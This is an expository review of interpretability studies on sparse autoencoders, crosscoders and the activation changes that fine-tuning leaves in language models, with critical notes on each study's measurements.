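For a hidden state h, a sparse autoencoder calculates an activation for every feature j in its dictionary, then rebuilds the hidden state from the active features:

activation of j = max(0, eⱼ · (h − b) + cⱼ), with all but the strongest set to zero

h ≈ b + Σ (activation of j) · dⱼ

Training adjusts all these vectors and constants so that only a few active features reconstruct each hidden state accurately. For example, the hidden state (3, 4) equals both 3 · (1, 0) + 4 · (0, 1) and 5 · (0.6, 0.8). The second expression uses one feature instead of two, so a dictionary that contains (0.6, 0.8) describes this state more sparsely.

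Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, trained several such dictionaries on layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B-Base. Each has 65,536 features, of which about 128 are active at a time. To grade a feature, a second language model reads ten passages from different documents that activate it strongly, and assigns a level:

| Level | Condition |
|---|---|
| 0 | No reusable rule covers at least six passages |
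| 1 (surface) | One rule about form alone explains at least eight |
| 2 (conceptual) | One concept or function is the best explanation for at least six |

Rules about form include exact words, fixed phrases, names, punctuation and markup. A feature counts as conceptual only if it reaches level 2 and no such rule is enough on its own to explain when it responds. A feature that responds to the word "wait" wherever the word occurs is a surface feature, while one that responds whenever someone abandons a plan, with or without the word "wait", is conceptual.

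Of 1,000 features drawn at random from a standard dictionary, which is trained on the hidden states of single tokens, 17.2 per cent were conceptual. The share was 34.8 per cent for a dictionary trained on the average hidden state of a passage of 32 to 512 tokens. The remaining features are not all surface features, because they also include those at level 0.

Both dictionaries were trained on the same text and the same layer of the same model, but the share of conceptual features is twice as high in one as in the other. This share therefore depends on the dictionary as well as the layer. Averaging over a passage dilutes the contribution of any one word, which probably allows more of the dictionary's features to represent the topic. Comparing layers would require dictionaries trained in the same way at each depth, and Wang and colleagues studied only one layer.

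They also tested whether features detect a concept without its usual words. After the passages were rewritten without cues such as "wait", the passage-level dictionary's backtracking feature still detected 66 per cent of them, compared with under 5 per cent for the token-level dictionaries. The test was harder for the token-level features because the rewrite specifically removed words that had activated them.

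### How the mix changes with depth

In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) examined existing dictionaries for the 12-layer GPT-2 small and observed that features for single words were most common in early layers and features for two-word sequences in later ones. They mention this in passing and give no counts by layer. A two-word sequence is as much a matter of form as a single word, so the shift is only in how much text a feature covers.

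Their detailed counts are for layer 8, where 76 per cent of the features responded to some single token without context. This figure is not a count of surface features as Wang and colleagues define them, because a conceptual feature for law might also respond to "lawyer" on its own. The other 24 per cent needed more context, and those that responded to none of 212,000 common short sequences seemed more semantic on inspection.

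Dooms and Wilhelm attribute much of the features' focus on single words to the training data, in which some short sequences occur more than a million times as often as others. A dictionary reduces its total error most by reproducing common words well. They therefore added a lookup table that supplies a fixed vector for the current token, so that the features could represent the rest. With the table, fewer than 5 per cent of the features responded to any single token. In a blind rating of 20 features per dictionary, average complexity rose from 1.7 to 3.0 on a scale from 1 (single words) to 5 (deep meaning).

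The sample is small, but as in Wang and colleagues' work, changing the dictionary changed the mix of features at a fixed layer. The lookup table also improved reconstruction at every layer from 5 to 11, so the identity of the current word remains a large part of the hidden state even near GPT-2's output.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) provides better evidence on depth, mainly from 25 evenly spaced layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its Jacobian lens assigns each vocabulary token a direction in the hidden states that makes the model more likely to produce that token. The J-space component of a hidden state is the part that a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, can describe.

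From about 38 to 92 per cent of the model's depth, where the lens is most informative, the J-space component carries persistent, abstract content. The top word in the lens tends to stay the same over neighbouring tokens there, as a topic would. Most sparse-autoencoder features lie outside the J-space, and Gurnee and colleagues report that these are mainly low-level features for syntax and bookkeeping. The J-space component never accounts for more than 10 per cent of the variance in the hidden states, even in the middle layers.

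The start of the range could be an artefact, because the lens may fail in early layers. Gurnee and colleagues tested this without the lens. They filled the blank in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" with a weighted mixture of two countries' input vectors. In the early layers, the hidden state moved smoothly from one country to the other as the weights changed. From about 38 per cent of the depth, it stayed close to one country and then switched abruptly to the other. The hidden state therefore starts to represent one country instead of a blend at about the depth where the lens output becomes readable, which is good evidence that something changes there.

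Features that Claude 3.5 Haiku shares between languages are also most common in its middle layers. Together, these results support a shift from words towards concepts by the middle of the network, but none of them provides a graded count of features at every layer.

Gurnee and colleagues also compared a base model with its post-trained version. After post-training, reactions typical of an assistant, such as empathy or concern about safety, appeared in the J-space while the model was still processing the user's message. This change in abstract content occurs before the model has to produce any words of a reply.

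### The base dictionary on a fine-tuned model

A dictionary trained on one model can also process the hidden states of a fine-tuned version of that model. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, did this with Gemma 3 1B. The starting model was already instruction-tuned, so the study doesn't cover the step from a base model to a chat model. Chopra trained four copies on different tasks, three with 2,000 examples each and the tool-use copy with only 50. He then ran the same texts through the original and tuned models and calculated the cosine similarity between their hidden states and between their feature activations. He did this at layers 7, 13 and 22 of 26 (relative depths of 0.27, 0.50 and 0.85).

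| Training task | States, layer 7 | States, layer 13 | States, layer 22 | Features, layer 7 | Features, layer 13 | Features, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 0.996 | 0.992 | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.830 | 0.557 |
| Maths problems | 0.996 | 0.993 | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.909 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.883 | 0.707 |
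| Tool use | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.957 | 0.873 |

By both measures, layer 22 changes most on every task. The features at layer 13 change less than those at layer 7 for maths and tool use, so the change does not grow steadily with depth.

Chopra concludes that the stable hidden states mask a large change in meaning, but the hidden states are less stable than the cosines suggest. For a single hidden state, a cosine of 0.96 means that the change is at least 28 per cent as long as the original vector. Cosine similarity also understates changes when all hidden states share a large component. For example, if fine-tuning turns (10, 1) into (10, −1), the cosine is 0.98, but without the shared 10 the two vectors point in opposite directions. The autoencoder subtracts a constant before it calculates activations, which could remove such a shared component.

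Thresholds can widen the gap further. If a feature becomes active at 1, a shift in its input from 0.9 to 1.1 takes its activation from 0 to 1.1. Part of the drop in feature similarity could therefore come from how the autoencoder works. Adding random changes of the same size to the original hidden states would show how much.

Chopra also reports that safety training affects early layers more than other kinds of training do, citing 30 disrupted features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. But his procedure lists the ten most affected features for each direction of change it flags as unusual, so the counts depend on how many directions it flagged (three at layer 7 and one at layer 22), however many features changed. The similarities in the table do not support the claim either, since safety training changed the hidden states at layer 7 less than training on maths or sentence comparison did.

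The study sorted the disrupted features into seven groups, including code, reasoning and text structure. At layer 22, code features made up four of the ten disrupted features (40 per cent) after training on sentence comparison and five of the 20 (25 per cent) after training on maths. The groups do not separate surface from conceptual features, because "reasoning" includes connecting words such as "therefore" as well as steps in an argument.

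### Reused features and the limits of the base dictionary

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, tested base models and the chat models fine-tuned from them, using two pairs each from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. They trained a dictionary on each base model at relative depths of about 0.35, 0.55 and 0.75, and measured the share of variance that its reconstructions missed. The base dictionaries worked at all three depths. Moving from general web text to conversations made the reconstructions about 5 per cent worse, and moving from the base model to the chat model added another 2 to 3 per cent, so about two thirds of the loss came from unfamiliar text rather than fine-tuning. Qwen's dictionaries lost very little, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to conversations in the base models' training data.

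They then ran the same web text through both models and picked out the tokens whose hidden states in the two models had a cosine similarity below 0.9. These were 13.0 per cent of tokens at the early depth, 17.1 per cent at the middle depth and 12.7 per cent at the late depth. This differs from the usual finding that late layers change most, but their deepest measurement was at a relative depth of 0.75, and in OLMo 2 the similarity between the two versions fell only after 0.88.

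On these tokens, largely different features from the base dictionary were active in the two models. The overlap, calculated in the same way as for translated texts in Claude 3.5 Haiku, was between 0.1 and 0.5. If each model has 100 active features, an overlap of 0.2 means the models share about 33 of them. Galichin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features are active and does not create new ones. They call this feature drift.

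Their strongest evidence concerns refusals at a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. They calculated the difference between the average hidden states for harmful and harmless requests, then approximated this direction with 64 features from the base dictionary. When they chose the features that responded most to harmful requests in the chat model, removing the approximated direction from the hidden states lowered the share of safe answers from 100 to about 10 per cent, as much as removing the true direction did. When they chose features in the same way from the base model's activations, the share fell only to about 70 per cent. Only five of the 64 features were in both sets.

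Existing features can thus capture enough of the refusal direction to control refusals. But the approximation had a cosine of only 0.51 with the true direction, so about three quarters of the true direction's squared length is unexplained. The chat template may account for some of the difference between the two sets, because Galichin and colleagues read the chat model's activations at the end of its template and the base model's at a line break.

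A dictionary trained on the base model can misrepresent a tuned model in two ways. If tuning adds a direction that the dictionary lacks, the new content may end up in the reconstruction error. On the tokens that changed most, this error was 0.3 to 0.7 times as large as the difference between the two models' hidden states, both measured as squared distances, so it was large enough to include new content. The new direction may also partly align with an old feature and activate it. A label such as "French wine", based on the original model, would then be wrong for the tuned model even though the activation is real.

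A dictionary trained on the base model is useful for finding old features that respond to new texts, especially when an intervention confirms their effect. Failing to find new features with it is only weak evidence that the tuned model has none, because the dictionary has no entries for them. Training a second dictionary on the tuned model would help. Galichin and colleagues' chat dictionaries did about 9 per cent better than the base ones, although some of that advantage comes from training on conversations.

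### Crosscoders and false new features

A crosscoder is one dictionary for both models. Each feature has a single activation for a given text but two directions, one per model:

base state ≈ Σ (activation of j) · dⱼ(base) + constant

chat state ≈ Σ (activation of j) · dⱼ(chat) + constant

If a feature's direction has a length of zero in the base model, it contributes nothing to the base model's reconstruction. Earlier work took such "chat-only" features to be concepts that the model had learned during fine-tuning. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, traced many of them to the training method instead. To keep few features active, the original crosscoder adds a penalty for each feature:

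penalty = activation · (length of base direction + length of chat direction)

This can produce false chat-only features in two ways. The first is complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature contributes 5 to the chat model's hidden state and 0.3 to the base model's. Representing the 0.3 would reduce the squared error by 0.09 but, with a penalty weight of 1, increase the penalty by 0.3. Training therefore sets the base direction to zero, even though the concept is present in the base model.

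The second is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder represents a shared concept with separate features for the two models. A chat-only feature and a base-only feature that are active on the same texts have the same total penalty as one shared feature, so training does not favor the shared one. Minder and colleagues found such pairs with identical directions.

To detect both problems, they took a feature's chat direction and calculated how strongly it is present in the base model. They chose the scale β that minimises

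Σ ‖β · activation · dⱼ(chat) − y‖²

where y is either the base model's reconstruction error or its reconstruction, and divided β by the same value for the chat model. A high ratio for the error indicates shrinkage, and a high ratio for the reconstruction indicates decoupling. In the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, most of the original crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only features failed the test.

Their remedy is BatchTopK, which drops the penalty and instead keeps only a fixed number of the strongest activations in each batch of texts, setting the others to zero. This removes the pressure to shorten a direction that helps reconstruct the base model. It also discourages duplicate features, because each one takes up a place that another feature could use. Most chat-only features from this crosscoder passed the test.

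An intervention by Minder and colleagues supports the difference. They fed the base model's hidden states into the chat model's later layers and added selected features. They ranked the 3,176 most chat-specific features from the BatchTopK crosscoder by the relative length of each feature's directions in the two models. Near the start of an answer, adding the top half closed 50 per cent of the gap to the chat model's predictions, while adding the bottom half closed 6 per cent. With the original crosscoder, the same ranking did not identify the features that closed more of the gap.

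Many of the remaining chat-only features seem conceptual. One responds when the user states something false, another to questions about the model's own experiences, and others to requests for dangerous instructions or to stereotypes. However, 40 per cent of the remaining features are active mainly on the markers of the chat template. These may still be conceptual, because a feature active on a marker can carry a summary of the request. A comparison without the template could therefore miss much of what tuning changed.

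These results do not settle the dispute over whether fine-tuning creates new features or reuses old ones. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder cannot show whether a chat-only feature is new or is an old one that has become active on different texts. Their main experiments also cover only one layer, so they don't show how the results vary with depth. Chopra used three depths, as did Galichin and colleagues, which is enough to compare early, middle and late layers but too few to locate a peak.

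### Averaged differences after narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on a single subject can leave an activation difference that is readable without any dictionary. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces* (ICLR 2026) compares the base and tuned models on random text unrelated to their training, averaging the difference between their hidden states at each of the first few token positions. The length of the resulting vector is the mean shift. Adding this vector to the model's hidden states made the model write text similar in form and general content to its fine-tuning data. The effect appeared in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including models trained to believe false facts.

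The trace therefore contains both the subject of the training texts, which is abstract information, and their format. CKA would not register such a constant shift. The researchers suspect overfitting, because mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data largely removed the trace. The result may not extend to chat models, whose training covers many subjects. The main analysis uses one layer in the middle of each network, so it shows that the subject can be read there but doesn't show at which depth the trace is strongest.
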